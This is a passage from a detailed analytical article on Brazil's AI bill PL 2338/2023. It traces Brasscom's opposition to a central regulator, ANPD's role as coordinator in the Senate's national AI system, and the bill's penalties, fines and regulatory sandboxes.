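# Brasscom and the design of the regulator under Brazil's AI bill PL 2338/2023

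## Brasscom's case against a central AI agency, 2022–2023

Brasscom is the trade association of Brazil's information and communication technology companies. Since 2022 it has been part of a dispute over whether a single authority or the existing regulators of banks, medicines, telecommunications and other industries should supervise artificial intelligence in Brazil. The dispute centres on PL 2338/2023 (*projeto de lei*, "bill"), a general AI bill that the Senate passed in December 2024 and sent to the Chamber of Deputies. Brasscom had opposed any central AI regulator. The Senate chose a compromise in which the sectoral regulators keep their powers and the data protection authority, ANPD, coordinates their work.

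Brasscom's full name translates as Association of Information and Communication Technology and Digital Technology Companies. Its members provide IT services, write and license software, make hardware or sell telecommunications services. Its executive president, Affonso Nina, told senators at a hearing in October 2023 that it had more than 80 member companies and corporate groups, from startups to multinationals with research centres in Brazil. Teaching and research institutions and NGOs also belong to it, according to the stenographic record of the hearing, Senado Federal's *10ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023). Many of these members would have to obey any AI law Congress passed.

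Most Brazilian regulators supervise a single industry, such as telecommunications (Anatel), electricity (ANEEL), medicines and other health products (Anvisa) or banking (the Central Bank). ANPD, by contrast, enforces the General Data Protection Law of 2018 (LGPD), which applies to almost every company and public body in the country because almost all of them hold personal data.

ANPD was also very small. According to its president, Waldemar Ortunho, in Senado Federal's *40ª Reunião da Comissão de Serviços de Infraestrutura* (2023), it started in November 2020 with 36 posts and an instruction not to create new expenses. Three years later it had 119 people on loan from other public bodies; he said its British equivalent had more than 900. Four people did monitoring, three or four handled sanctions and four dealt with security incidents. Between them they had received 2,647 petitions and complaints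 and 730 incident reports.

### From PL 21/2020 to PL 2338/2023

Others had proposed leaving AI to the sectoral regulators before Brasscom did. The Chamber of Deputies had passed a short AI bill, PL 21/2020, in September 2021. Caroline Tauk, a federal judge, helped the bill's sponsor, deputy Eduardo Bismarck, write the original draft. According to the Senado Federal transcript, she told the hearing where Nina also spoke that the drafters wanted to lay down principles and let each public body issue rules for its own field, because AI systems and their risks differ so much. Tauk called this "regulated self-regulation".

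The Chamber's bill and two bills by senators began to move through the Senate together on 3 February 2022 (Pacheco, 2023, *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023*). Two weeks later Rodrigo Pacheco, then the Senate's president, appointed a commission of jurists to draft a replacement for all three. The jurists heard more than seventy specialists, received 102 written submissions and commissioned a study of AI regulation in over thirty OECD countries. They delivered a report and a draft law on 6 December 2022, and Pacheco introduced the draft the following year as PL 2338/2023.

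Marcela Mattiuzzo, speaking for the competition-law institute Ibrac in Senado Federal's *11ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023), said that PL 21/2020 had been a bill of principles, whereas the new bill gave rights to people affected by AI and duties to those who build or operate it. Rights and duties need somebody to enforce them, so the question of the regulator became much more pressing than in 2021.

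### The argument of June 2022

On 10 June 2022, Brasscom emailed the jurists a 21-page submission, *Considerações sobre Inteligência Artificial*.

It begins with timing. A regulator can write rules before any harm has occurred (ex ante), on the basis of a forecast of how companies will behave and what might go wrong. Or it can wait until a market failure has appeared and write rules from the evidence (ex post). Brasscom listed four weaknesses of rules made in advance:

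1. Regulators' own biases and interests can get into them.
2. They tend to be rigid, since nobody fully knows yet what needs regulating, or how much.
3. They rest on predictions and possibilities instead of facts, and so may not match reality.
4. Their drafters tend to look at one sector and ignore how the others differ.

For a technology still in development, it added, such rules may turn out to be useless, or may stifle innovation altogether.

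The second and third points are reasonable worries about any law on a fast-moving technology. But Brasscom named no weakness of waiting, and the obvious one is that somebody has to suffer the harm first. That may be tolerable for a bad film recommendation, but it is much less so for software that decides which emergency call gets an ambulance first. Brasscom also gave no example of a rule that had failed in any of the four ways.

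Brasscom asked for a mix of binding law, co-regulation and voluntary norms, and wrote that Brazil's choice was not just between having an AI law and having none. It recommended using the theory of responsive regulation to decide the mix.

In Brasscom's account, responsive regulation is a pyramid. Self-regulation is at the base and covers most situations, with companies writing internal policies and cooperating and talking with the regulator. Command is at the top, where the state issues warnings and imposes fines and other sanctions only when strictly necessary. Brasscom expected that companies could adapt their own rules as the technology changed, which a statute cannot do, and that firms in very different industries would not have to follow one set of requirements.

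Brasscom also claimed that some Brazilian agencies, including Anatel and ANEEL, were already adopting responsive regulation. This would be a good argument with evidence, but Brasscom cited no regulation, case or result from either agency. It also described the European Union's AI Act, then still a proposal, as a related approach because duties under the act increase with the risk of the system. Under responsive regulation, however, the state gets tougher when a company misbehaves or stops cooperating. The European scheme imposes heavy duties on high-risk systems from the first day, however well their makers behave, so it is a fairly pure example of the ex ante rules that Brasscom had just criticised.

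### No agency, and a council without powers

Brasscom made its central demand in half a sentence on the document's second-to-last page. It held that Brazil should not establish a central regulatory agency for AI and that sectoral regulators should deal with AI in regulated sectors. It did not say who should deal with AI elsewhere. The document gives no separate argument for the demand, so readers have to infer one from the earlier pages: AI takes too many forms for a single rulebook, risk depends on context, and an industry's regulator knows that context best.

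In place of an agency Brasscom proposed an advisory council, with equal representation for government, business and civil society, and with people from agencies such as Anatel and ANEEL taking part. It would have four tasks:

- promote studies on AI, including research, standards, education, security and economic competitiveness;
- issue recommendations on standards, governance, commercial application and security;
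- propose research and development programmes and encourage their spread across the country;
- take part in national and international technical forums.

The council could not bind or punish anyone. It could recommend a safety standard, but a company could ignore the recommendation. It also could not inspect a system or settle a disagreement between two regulators.

Brasscom wanted everyday control of AI to rely on voluntary tools. It listed international standards, certification by internationally recognized independent bodies, impact assessments, seals and codes of conduct. The standards included those of the ISO/IEC committee on AI and the risk management framework that the US standards institute NIST was then drafting. Companies would assess their own systems, weighing the severity and likelihood of harm against the benefits of using AI and the disadvantages of not using it. But Brasscom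 accepted that the law could require an assessment of any system that might meet the criteria for high risk, provided the details stayed in industry codes and standards.

Brasscom argued that companies that demonstrate accountability should get credit for it in public procurement and face lighter sanctions when something goes wrong. The 2023 bill partly adopted the proposal on sanctions.

### Who checks the company's own answer?

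Brasscom wanted the law to cover only high-risk systems. It opposed listing high-risk activities in the statute and wanted each organisation to classify its own systems case by case. Under this proposal, the law would not apply to a system that the company itself judged low-risk. A company that identified a high risk could also add safeguards and then judge the remaining risk low enough to fall outside the legal criteria.

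Brasscom expected companies to assess their own systems honestly because they are best placed to make the assessment, developers need public trust, and good practice would set off a "race to the top". The first reason is probably true, at least for the technical side. The second works where the people at risk are customers who can see a failure and go elsewhere, but often they aren't. For example, when a screening program rejects a job applicant, the customer who bought the program is the employer.

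In the same document, Brasscom also relied on a less flattering view of incentives, writing that organisations will have more reason to invest in safeguards if doing so reduces their regulatory burden. That is true, but a company that considers regulatory burden when choosing safeguards will presumably also consider it when choosing a label.

Liability in court could supply some of the missing pressure to classify systems correctly, if companies had to pay for damage caused by systems they mislabelled. But Brasscom also opposed strict liability, under which a company pays whether or not it was at fault. It preferred a lighter rule based on fault, with the burden of proof reversed in specific cases. It argued that AI systems can cause harm that nobody in the supply chain could have foreseen. This is a serious point about fairness to developers, but the lighter rule would remove one check on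 how companies classify their own systems.

Pacheco's bill, like Brasscom's scheme, lets a company classify its own system first, but only the bill lets someone overrule the company. The supplier makes a preliminary assessment before putting a system on the market and keeps a record of it, even if it concludes that the system is not high-risk. The authority may then order a reclassification or demand an impact assessment, and a supplier whose assessment was fraudulent, incomplete or untrue risks penalties. Unlike Brasscom, the jurists also wrote a list of fourteen high-risk uses into the bill, including credit scoring, recruitment and medical applications.

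The pyramid also depends on the threat of punishment at the top, since companies have a reason to cooperate at the base if they know they will be punished when they stop. A regulator therefore needs to notice when self-regulation has failed, and needs the legal power and staff to act. A sectoral regulator can do this only within its existing powers, and an advisory council cannot do it at all. Brasscom's theory therefore requires a stronger state than its institutional proposal provides, at least outside the well-regulated industries.

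ANPD's supervision, which Ortunho called "responsive" in the Senado Federal transcript, offers some evidence of how the theory works in practice. Its inspectors talk to a company as long as it shows good will, and open sanction proceedings when talking no longer works. Ortunho justified this approach on grounds Brasscom would have welcomed, saying that fines often fail and that some Brazilian companies owe their regulators more in fines than the companies are worth. His example was a 2021 case about data sharing between WhatsApp and Facebook, in which Facebook changed its platform internationally to meet one of Brazil's transparency demands.

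So dialogue can persuade even a very large company. But ANPD had brought in the consumer protection secretariat, the competition authority and federal prosecutors, and a company facing all four has good reason to cooperate. The sanctions team, at the top of the pyramid, has only three or four people for a law that covers the whole economy.

### The authority in the original bill

The jurists proposed the opposite of what Brasscom had asked for in a regulator. Under Pacheco's bill, the executive branch would designate a "competent authority" from within the federal administration, and Article 33 makes this authority the central body for applying the law and setting rules under it. The authority could regulate impact assessments and certification procedures, add to the list of high-risk uses, and inspect and punish companies.

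The bill does not name ANPD or any other body as the authority, and it does not provide for an advisory council. Sectoral regulators keep their powers. Article 34 requires them and the authority to coordinate their activities through a permanent forum, and the authority must consult the relevant regulator before it adds to the high-risk list. A sectoral regulator that runs a regulatory sandbox (a supervised trial under relaxed rules) involving AI must inform the authority, which may comment. The bill does not say what happens if the two disagree, although the phrase "central body" suggests that the authority would prevail.

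### The hearings of October 2023

A temporary Senate committee on AI held a series of hearings on the bill. The hearing on the afternoon of 24 October covered regulatory models, with "centralised or decentralised" on the agenda (Senado Federal, *9ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, 2023). Brasscom was not among the six speakers. Senator Marcos Pontes, who chaired the hearing, opened by suggesting that each agency handle AI in its own sector and that a central point, "a council, for example", gather the information. This was close to Brasscom's position, but Pontes's council would also take decisions.

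Miriam Wimmer, a director of ANPD who had also sat on the commission of jurists, argued that Brazil did not have to choose between a central authority and sectoral regulators. She said a central authority could not replace the sectoral regulators' expertise. Under the LGPD, banks still answer to the Central Bank, while ANPD has the final administrative say on how the data protection law is interpreted. Wimmer proposed the same arrangement for AI, with a central authority, a forum of sectoral regulators and an advisory council for the public. Brasscom wanted the council to replace the central authority.

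Rodrigo Ferreira, the data protection officer of the national mint, made the most developed case against a central authority. He argued that rules should be sectoral because the risks of a self-driving car, a medical device and a credit score have little in common, and much of the danger comes from parts that are not AI, such as sensors or robotics. He thought a central authority would be counterproductive even if it only coordinated, because coordination is a job for elected government and not for technocrats, among whom he included himself.

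Ferreira and Wimmer were partly arguing from the same fact, that several regulators may have a claim on different stages of one AI product. Ferreira expected a central authority to add another layer of overlap, while Wimmer expected the regulators to contradict each other without one. Wimmer could point to the LGPD as a working example, but also had an institutional interest, since ANPD was openly asking for the role. Two colleagues had made the same request in the preceding week. Ortunho had called ANPD the "natural authority" for AI, and Lucas Borges de Carvalho, in Senado Federal's *7ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023), had argued that most high-risk uses involve personal data. All three conceded that ANPD would need strengthening.

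The remaining Brazilian speakers leaned towards regulation by sector agencies, to different degrees. Abraão Balbino of Anatel said that a regulatory culture takes many years to develop and that no one could build a body capable of all this in one year. Loren Spíndola of the software association ABES preferred principles-based regulation and argued that consumer, civil, criminal and data protection law already gave victims a remedy. Hélio Moraes of the Brazil-Canada Chamber of Commerce wanted something closer to Wimmer's model, in which an authority with general competence over cross-cutting questions would work with agencies that have expertise in each sector. Business groups did not share one position on this, and these speakers' views are not evidence of Brasscom's.

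Nina spoke for Brasscom the next day, the last of eight speakers. Brasscom's case had become simpler and more economic. According to the Senado Federal transcript, Nina said that Brazil had missed earlier waves of technology and should not adopt a law that acted as a "handbrake" on this one. Nina argued that the country should regulate applications of AI rather than the technology itself, since Anvisa, for example, could already regulate a medicine developed with AI.

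Anvisa is an odd choice of example, because drug approval is about the strictest ex ante regulation there is, and the maker has to prove its case before selling anything. The example does show that a sectoral regulator can cover an AI-designed product without any AI law, because it tests the product however it was designed. The example works less well when the product is itself an algorithm. According to the Senado Federal record, Fernando Malerbi of the Brazilian Diabetes Society had told senators six days earlier that the law remained unclear for such products. He had discussed the matter with Anvisa's staff, whom he praised, but did not know, for instance, whether software that gives a diagnosis by itself would face different rules from software that assists a doctor.

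Nina's sharpest objection was that Brazil would waste its chance in education if it created a regulator that required every educational application to be screened before it reached the market. PL 2338/2023, as Pacheco introduced it, contains no such general requirement. The supplier does the preliminary assessment itself. For a high-risk system, it must also carry out an impact assessment and share both with the authority, but it does not have to wait for permission. The bill does let the authority set procedures for certifying high-risk systems, and a zealous regulator might eventually have used that power to require approval before release.

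## The Senate's national AI system and the business response, 2024

Senator Eduardo Gomes, the committee's rapporteur, published a draft on 24 April 2024, six months after the hearings. It replaced Pacheco's "central body" with a network of public authorities called the National AI Regulation and Governance System (SIA). The executive branch would later choose one authority to coordinate the others.

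In its comments, the competition authority, CADE (2024), listed the proposed members of the SIA: the coordinator, the sectoral regulators, CADE itself, self-regulation bodies and accredited certifiers. Private organisations would therefore have belonged to the same system as the Central Bank and Anvisa.

Another clause gave self-regulation even more weight. It gave the coordinator full powers over economic activities without a sectoral regulator, except, apparently, those with an accredited self-regulation body. An unregulated industry might then have avoided state oversight by setting up its own body. ANPD (2024) objected that self-regulation should complement state regulation, not block it. The June draft dropped the exception and removed self-regulation bodies and certifiers from the SIA.

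### What the two authorities asked for

ANPD and CADE both sent the committee comments in May. ANPD supported the "hybrid" design and again asked to lead it, because its data protection work already spans public bodies and private industries. But it wanted to do much more than coordinate. Under its amendments:

- only the coordinating authority could apply the law's sanctions;
- its powers over AI would prevail over the related powers of other public bodies;
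- it would have the final administrative say on what the law means;
- it could write AI rules for regulated sectors too, after hearing their regulators.

ANPD argued that a single interpretation would make the law predictable for companies, and that citizens' rights should not change completely from one sector to another. It also thought a split between "full" powers in some sectors and partial powers in others would be hard to apply. That worry turns out to be well founded, but ANPD's solution would have left the sectoral regulators with only an advisory role on AI. For example, the Central Bank would have given its opinion on a rule for credit models, but ANPD would have made the decision. This is quite close to the central regulator that Brasscom had rejected in 2022.

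CADE dealt with how the authorities would work together. A 2019 law already requires regulatory agencies to report possible violations of competition law they find to the competition authorities, and lets those authorities ask the agencies for technical opinions. CADE wanted similar provisions for AI, including rules on sharing information and a power to investigate high-risk systems jointly. One authority would request a joint investigation and the others would have to agree. CADE's main reason was that regulators acting separately could give a company contradictory orders.

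The Senate text adopted the joint investigations and the duty to inform CADE, but CADE lost its named seat. It also does not fit easily into the text's definition of a sectoral authority, because competition law applies to every sector. Its membership in the SIA would depend on a list that the executive draws up.

### Two business letters

Twenty-four business organisations responded to the April draft on 3 May by sending the committee Fórum Empresarial's *Marco Regulatório da IA* (2024). They welcomed the SIA as an important advance because it recognised the sectoral regulators. But they objected to giving one authority precedence over the rest, which they expected to cause legal uncertainty whenever its powers conflicted with those of an existing agency.

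The signatories wanted a collegiate SIA, in which no agency would rank above another, and asked the Senate to delete the articles on the coordinating authority's powers. But they accepted ANPD's leading role in personal data. They pointed out that the LGPD already gives ANPD that role for any technology, including AI, so a new law need not create it again. They therefore objected to having any lead authority for AI much more than to ANPD itself.

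*Diretrizes e alternativas para o debate sobre o Marco Regulatório*, an undated open letter from 36 organisations, warned that a central regulator with power to make rules and impose sanctions could add complexity and bureaucracy, and so weaken the protection of rights. The signatories preferred to strengthen existing regulators. They cited as evidence rules already in force, such as financial regulations that cover credit-risk models and an Anvisa resolution on software used as a medical device.

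Like Nina's Anvisa example of 2023, these rules show what an established regulator can do without a new law, but they provide little evidence about industries that have no regulator. The letter also included no case in which a central authority had weakened anyone's rights.

In the same letter, the 36 organisations asked for coordination to prevent contradictory rules and resolve disputes over which agency has authority. They suggested that existing institutions could do this if the state strengthened them. They therefore accepted the need for a coordinator but opposed giving a central body the power to make rules and impose penalties. Neither letter explained how equal agencies would reach a decision if two of them disagreed.

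The usual reply to both letters is that somebody has to prevent those contradictions. Otherwise, a company that sells one system to banks, hospitals and telephone operators could face three definitions of an adequate impact assessment. This would burden both business and the public, and a coordinator could reduce that burden by setting a common minimum. That is a reason to have common rules and some way of ending disputes, but it does not by itself justify the much wider powers that ANPD had requested.

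Eleven organisations, including the software association ABES, signed both letters. Brasscom signed neither, and no 2024 statement of its own about the SIA has been found, so it is unclear whether it still opposed any central authority, as it had in 2022, or had come to accept a coordinator with limited powers.

### ANPD gets the job, with fewer powers

The committee's report of 18 June named ANPD as coordinator, according to DataGuidance's *Brazil* (2024). In *Parecer*, Gomes (2024) defended this design by arguing that ANPD would reduce the difference in treatment between regulated industries and unregulated ones that also use AI intensively. Gomes also argued that a system built on sectoral authorities still needed "some point of coordination", because uneven rules could distort competition. Gomes cited British and American policy as models and presented the design as compatible with the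 decentralised approach of PL 21/2020, the Chamber's earlier bill.

ANPD's influence over other regulators shrank from draft to draft. In the April draft, the coordinating authority had to comment whenever another regulator made rules, though its comments were not binding. The June draft made commenting optional. By December, that provision had been removed, along with the wording that reserved the law's sanctions for the coordinating authority.

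Gomes presented the committee's last version in *Complementação de Voto* in early December. Its article numbers may differ from those of the revised text that the Senate attached to the file later that month. Article 45 puts four elements in the SIA: ANPD, the sectoral authorities, a council for regulatory cooperation (CRIA) and a committee of experts and scientists (CECIA). The executive decides which regulators join and who sits on the council and the committee.

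CRIA resembles the advisory council that Brasscom had wanted instead of an agency. It can suggest actions, carry out studies, hold public debates and produce guidelines. It cannot punish companies, but unlike Brasscom's council, it would work alongside authorities that can. Business also has no guaranteed place in CRIA. Senator Laércio Oliveira proposed giving business confederations three seats in the SIA, but Gomes refused because the system exists to coordinate public bodies, not to represent interests.

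The text divides the main tasks as follows.

| Task | ANPD | Sectoral regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Issues general rules | Issues specific rules for its sector, within the general ones |
| High-risk uses | Gives general guidance on rights and publishes the combined list | Decides which uses in its sector count as high-risk |
| Impact assessments | Sets the procedure and minimum requirements, with the other SIA members | Receives and analyses the assessments |
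| Serious incidents | Sets the reporting procedure, with the other SIA members | Receives reports and can order a company to limit the harm |
| Sanctions | Sets the procedure and criteria; punishes companies in activities without a regulator | Punishes companies within its existing legal powers |

ANPD can also audit high-risk systems, represent Brazil in international bodies and receive anonymous complaints. In May it had asked for the exclusive right to punish, precedence over other regulators and the final say on interpretation, but it got none of these.

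### When regulators disagree

The text defines the SIA as a system without hierarchical subordination. Sectoral regulators must follow ANPD's general rules, but their own decisions prevail on the "technical and specific aspects" of AI in their markets. This division works as long as everyone agrees on what is general and what is specific, but some rules, such as one on how to test a model for discrimination, could easily be both.

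If ANPD and the other regulator disagree, they can sign an agreement dividing the work or discuss the problem in CRIA. The federal administration also has a mediation and conciliation chamber. Under the June draft, this chamber would resolve disputes between ANPD and the other members. The December text only requires the executive to define its role.

So no member of the SIA can end a dispute by giving another an order. In this respect, the final design is closer to the collegiate system of the May letter than ANPD's title of "competent authority" suggests. It also leaves part of the coordination problem unsolved, since a regulator that refuses to sign an agreement can keep applying its own rules until mediation or a court stops it.

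### A bank's credit model

For a bank that uses AI to decide who gets a loan, the Central Bank would be the sectoral regulator, assuming the executive puts it on the list of members. The Central Bank would first have to decide whether the model is high-risk.

The April draft named credit scoring as a high-risk use. In the June report, Gomes rejected a proposal to remove it, arguing that such systems undeniably have serious consequences for people. The December text omits credit scoring from its list of twelve high-risk uses. The Central Bank might still treat it as high-risk under a broader item on the list, which covers systems that decide access to essential private or public services. The SIA could also add it as a new category.

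If the model counts as high-risk, the bank must assess its impact under the common procedure, and the developer must share the assessment with the Central Bank. A rejected applicant can ask for an explanation, contest the decision and seek human review. The Central Bank supervises the model and can punish the bank. ANPD sets deadlines and procedures for explanations. It also continues to enforce the LGPD, since the model uses applicants' personal data.

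If the Central Bank decides that the model is not high-risk, most of these duties do not apply. If ANPD disagrees because it suspects that the model treats applicants from poor neighbourhoods unfairly, it cannot overrule the Central Bank on its own. It can order a reclassification, but only "in collaboration" with the sectoral authorities and after the bank has had a chance to defend itself. It might also audit the model, because its audit power extends to systems with significant legal effects.

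The business letters are at their most persuasive here. The Central Bank knows credit models, and the rules that the 36 organisations cited already require banks to manage the risks of using them. But those rules cover financial risk, and a model that predicts defaults accurately can still discriminate unlawfully. A second authority that starts from the applicant's rights could notice discrimination that the Central Bank has less reason to look for.

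### A hiring program in a shoe shop

Article 47 makes ANPD the residual regulator, with full power to make rules, supervise and punish in economic activities that have no regulator of their own. For example, if a chain of shoe shops buys a program to rank job applicants, ANPD would regulate its use because Brazil has no agency for shoe shops. The program would count as high-risk because the December list of high-risk uses includes recruitment and the screening of candidates.

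ANPD could therefore tell developers how to test hiring programs for discrimination, examine an impact assessment, audit the program and, in serious cases, suspend it. The text is a little careless in places. For example, it requires incident reports to go to "the sectoral authority", but some businesses, such as shoe shops, do not have one. ANPD's full powers presumably cover these cases.

Under a purely sectoral model, nobody would have these tasks. Apart from consumer law, the applicant would still have the protection of the general law against discrimination, which a court can enforce. A CV is also personal data, so ANPD could act under the LGPD, which lets people request a review of automated decisions in some cases. The 24 organisations had a fair point when they wrote that ANPD already has a role whenever AI processes such data.

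But these remedies usually begin with a complaint, and rejected applicants seldom know that a program ranked them and almost never know how it ranked everyone else. A single applicant can't detect this kind of discrimination because it shows up in the results for thousands of people, which the developer or a regulator with access to the system can study. The duties to test, document and assess the program are meant to find the problem earlier, but someone has to enforce them.

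The open letter from the 36 organisations proposed that technical bodies fill any gaps through regulations instead of a new statute. It is hard to say which technical body would do this for the shoe shop. If Congress or the executive picked one and gave it the necessary powers, it would still be creating a residual regulator.

The Senate text also has a gap if a bank buys the same hiring program. Banking has a regulator, so ANPD's residual power does not clearly apply. But the Central Bank may act only within its existing legal powers, which concern banking, not recruitment. ANPD could still use its general powers and the LGPD, and the two authorities could sign an agreement. Even so, the case supports ANPD's warning in May that the line between full and partial powers would be hard to draw.

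### The vote of December 2024

Several senators tried to remove ANPD's role as residual regulator. Carlos Portinho and Mecias de Jesus argued that the text gave ANPD the same power twice and concentrated too much authority in it. They were right about the repetition, since Articles 46 and 47 say almost the same thing. Gomes kept both articles and replied that ANPD would not overlap with other regulators, because it would act only where an activity had no other regulator. Marcos Rogério, the opposition leader, also proposed deleting Article 47 in a separate amendment, which failed.

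Rogério won more concessions on free speech. Gomes removed the systems used by internet applications from the high-risk list after opponents complained that the item was too vague and could threaten free expression. Rogério told Brasil de Fato that the text had improved but still needed care in places. The committee approved the text unanimously on 5 December, according to *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*, an analysis by Data Privacy Brasil, a civil society group that welcomed the result.

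The full Senate passed the bill on 10 December in a symbolic vote, which records no individual votes. Congresso em Foco's *Senado aprova regulamentação das IAs* reported that three senators, Hamilton Mourão, Cleitinho and Eduardo Girão, declared their opposition. The committee text gave the executive two years to provide ANPD with the resources for its new work but did not specify an amount. ANPD had run its monitoring with four people a year earlier, so this provision was probably as important as anything in the article on its powers. The bill went to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025, according to the Senado Federal record.

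## Fines, sandboxes and codes of conduct in the Senate text of December 2024

Under the Senate text, regulators could punish a company that breaks the AI law with anything from a warning to an order to shut down its system. Companies could lighten their burden by testing a product in a regulatory sandbox, or by writing codes of conduct and getting some credit for following them.

Most of these rules are in Articles 38 to 57 of the version that Gomes presented on 3 December, two days before the committee approved a slightly amended text.

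### Who can punish a company, and how

Article 50 lists six penalties:

- a warning;
- a fine;
- publication of the offence, once the authority has confirmed it;
- a ban from sandboxes for up to five years;
- partial or total suspension of the system's development, supply or operation, either temporarily or for good;
- a ban on processing particular databases.

Public bodies face the same penalties except fines. If a company develops, supplies or uses a system in the prohibited "excessive risk" category, the authority must at least fine the company and suspend part of its activities.

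The text divides the power to punish between ANPD and the sectoral regulators, but is less clear about emergencies. If a system could cause harm that is hard to repair, Article 50 lets ANPD act before a case ends and impose a fine to force the company to comply. The clause does not mention sectoral regulators. If a bank's credit model were doing serious damage, the Central Bank could order the bank to limit the harm under the separate rules on serious incidents, but it is unclear whether it could also impose this kind of fine.

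Authorities must weigh twelve factors when they choose a penalty. Some concern the offence, such as its seriousness, the harm done and the profit the company made or hoped to make. Others can help the company, including good faith, cooperation, prompt correction and a policy of good governance. Internal procedures for reducing risk also count, but only if the company can prove it has used them repeatedly.

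None of these factors has a fixed value. ANPD would have to hold a public consultation and publish a method for calculating penalties. Regulators could also settle a case by signing an agreement with the company to end the problem. This leaves room for the responsive regulation that Brasscom recommended in 2022, although no rule requires a warning before a fine.

Under Article 79, the ban on excessive-risk systems would take effect 180 days after the law's publication, but the penalties in Article 50 would take effect only after 730 days. For about eighteen months, a company could break the ban without facing any of the new law's penalties, and regulators would have to rely on other laws.

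### How large a fine can be

The text limits fines to R$50 million per offence or 2% of the revenue of the company's group in Brazil in its last financial year, excluding taxes. It is unclear how the two limits interact.

The law firm BMA summarised the 2023 bill as limiting a fine to R$50 million in total per offence, with private companies paying up to 2% of revenue. In that wording, R$50 million is most naturally an overall cap. The December version has an extra "or" (*ou*) before the 2%, which might turn the two limits into alternatives. The word does not fit the grammar of the sentence and may just be a drafting mistake, but it makes a large difference to the maximum fine:

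| Group revenue in Brazil | 2% of revenue | Maximum if R$50 million is a cap | Maximum if the higher limit applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| R$10 million | R$200,000 | R$200,000 | R$50 million |
| R$1 billion | R$20 million | R$20 million | R$50 million |
| R$5 billion | R$100 million | R$50 million | R$100 million |

The cap is the more plausible reading because the clause still describes the fine as limited "in total" to R$50 million, and the alternative would expose a startup to a fine of five times its annual revenue. An authority would be unlikely to impose such a fine, since it must consider the company's finances and keep the penalty proportionate. Congress could remove the doubt by deleting one word.

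If R$50 million is a cap, it limits fines for companies with revenue above R$2.5 billion, and the maximum fine falls as a share of revenue as they grow. The maximum is 1% of revenue for a group with revenue of R$5 billion and 0.1% for one with R$50 billion. The largest companies would probably worry more about suspension than about fines.

The limit also applies to each offence, and Article 50 does not explain how to count offences. If a hiring program unlawfully rejects a thousand applicants, ANPD might count one offence or many. ANPD's method for calculating penalties could therefore matter as much as the figures in the law.

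### Two penalties for the same act

Opponents of these penalties argued that companies could be punished twice for the same act (*bis in idem*), because consumer law and the LGPD already penalize some of the same conduct. The industry confederation CNI also demanded in 2025 that the law avoid duplicate sanctions.

On 2 December 2024, Senator Mecias de Jesus proposed in *Emenda (ao PL 2338/2023)* applying the AI law's penalties only where no other rule already punished the conduct, and banning combined penalties for the same conduct. He feared that overlapping fines would turn the law into a way of raising revenue, and wanted the proceeds to go to the national science and technology fund.

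Gomes rejected the amendment, saying he had already considered similar ones. His text takes nearly the opposite position. The new penalties do not replace those in the consumer code, the LGPD or other specific laws, but an authority must take into account any final administrative penalty the company has already received for the same act.

Suppose the shoe-shop chain ignores a rejected applicant's request for a review of its hiring program's decision. The applicant may have a right to that review under both the LGPD and the AI bill, so the chain might break two laws at once, and ANPD enforces both. If ANPD had already imposed a final fine under the LGPD, it would have to consider that fine before setting a second one, but it would not have to subtract the first fine or drop the second case.

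The complaint about double punishment has a real basis. The problem is more serious when several authorities are involved. If a bank ignored a customer's challenge to a refused loan, the Central Bank, ANPD and the consumer authorities might all open cases at the same time, and none would have a final penalty to take into account until another had finished its case.

But many overlaps involve more than one violation. If the chain also failed to assess the program's impact and collected applicants' medical records without a legal basis, it would have broken two separate duties. Punishing it for both would be like fining a driver for speeding and for driving without a licence.

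The amendment would also have let a small penalty in another law displace a larger one under the AI law for the same conduct. Only sectoral regulators could have imposed the AI law's penalties, so the shoe-shop chain, which has no sectoral regulator, could not have faced them. A simpler solution would be to require the second authority to deduct the first fine from its own when both concern the same act and the same harm. Neither the amendment nor the Senate text does this.

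Another part of the amendment was better. For minor offences, Jesus wanted the regulator to send the company a notice before opening a case, and to close the matter if the company fixed the problem. This would have added the cooperative first step in Brasscom's pyramid.

### What a sandbox would offer

Under Article 55, ANPD and the sectoral regulators must promote and authorise sandboxes for AI. They can open one on their own initiative or when a company or other organisation applies, and can run it jointly with private partners. Participants test a system for a limited time, under a specific plan, before it reaches the market.

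The regulator may exempt sandbox participants from "rules under its competence", which presumably excludes the rules of other authorities. If the Central Bank ran a sandbox for credit models, it could suspend some banking rules, but participants would still have to obey the LGPD unless ANPD joined and granted its own exemption. As under the 2023 bill, the Central Bank would have to inform ANPD, which could comment. The two authorities could share a sandbox but would not have to.

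Sandbox participants remain liable for harm to third parties, a rule that Articles 38 and 57 state in almost the same words. If an experimental model wrongly refused someone a loan, the applicant could still seek compensation. A judge would have to shift the burden of proof to the defendant if the applicant was in a weak position or if the way the system works made proof excessively costly. This seems fair, since the applicant gets none of the profit from the experiment and may not know about it.

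Small companies, startups and research institutions get priority access to the sandbox if they meet the entry conditions. Regulators may also create ways to reduce these organizations' regulatory costs. Outside the sandbox, Article 67 requires sectoral regulators to set different criteria for systems from small companies and startups that help to develop the national technology industry. These criteria must take into account how many people a system affects, so a very small company whose system affects millions of people might not get much relief.

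Matthew Reisman of the Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), a data policy organisation based in Washington and London, told senators in September 2024 that the bill gave companies little incentive to use sandboxes (Senado Federal, *Notas Taquigráficas*, 2024). The December text only partly addresses this criticism. A company may get an exemption, but the sandbox articles do not guarantee that it will avoid a fine if it follows the agreed plan and something still goes wrong.

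Companies may also need sandboxes less than under earlier drafts. At the same hearing, the lawyer Luis Fernando Prado argued that the law should not punish failures during testing, since the purpose of a test is to find them. CNI's lawyer, Christina Aires Dias, complained that developers would have to program with a regulator sitting beside them. In November, Gomes exempted research, development and testing before a product reaches the market, except for tests in real conditions. A company could then test a credit model on old loan records without a sandbox. It would need one mainly for trials on real applicants, which are also the most likely to harm someone.

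In May, the think tank ITS Rio (2024) criticised the short time for comments on the April draft and asked for a calendar of hearings with the public and industry, as well as online tools for participation. It also pointed out that the Senate did not formally explain which suggestions it had accepted or why, although the Central Bank does this in its own consultations.

Its director, Ronaldo Lemos, took the complaint further in September. He compared the bill to a football team made up only of defenders, because it dealt with the risks of AI but did little for workers' skills or Brazil's ability to compete. His best example was health, where the government's national AI plan promotes AI but the bill treated many medical uses as high-risk. A sandbox could ease this conflict, since Anvisa could let a company test a diagnostic tool under supervision while keeping it in the high-risk category.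 The sandbox would not address training or investment, which Lemos also wanted the law to cover.

### Codes of conduct

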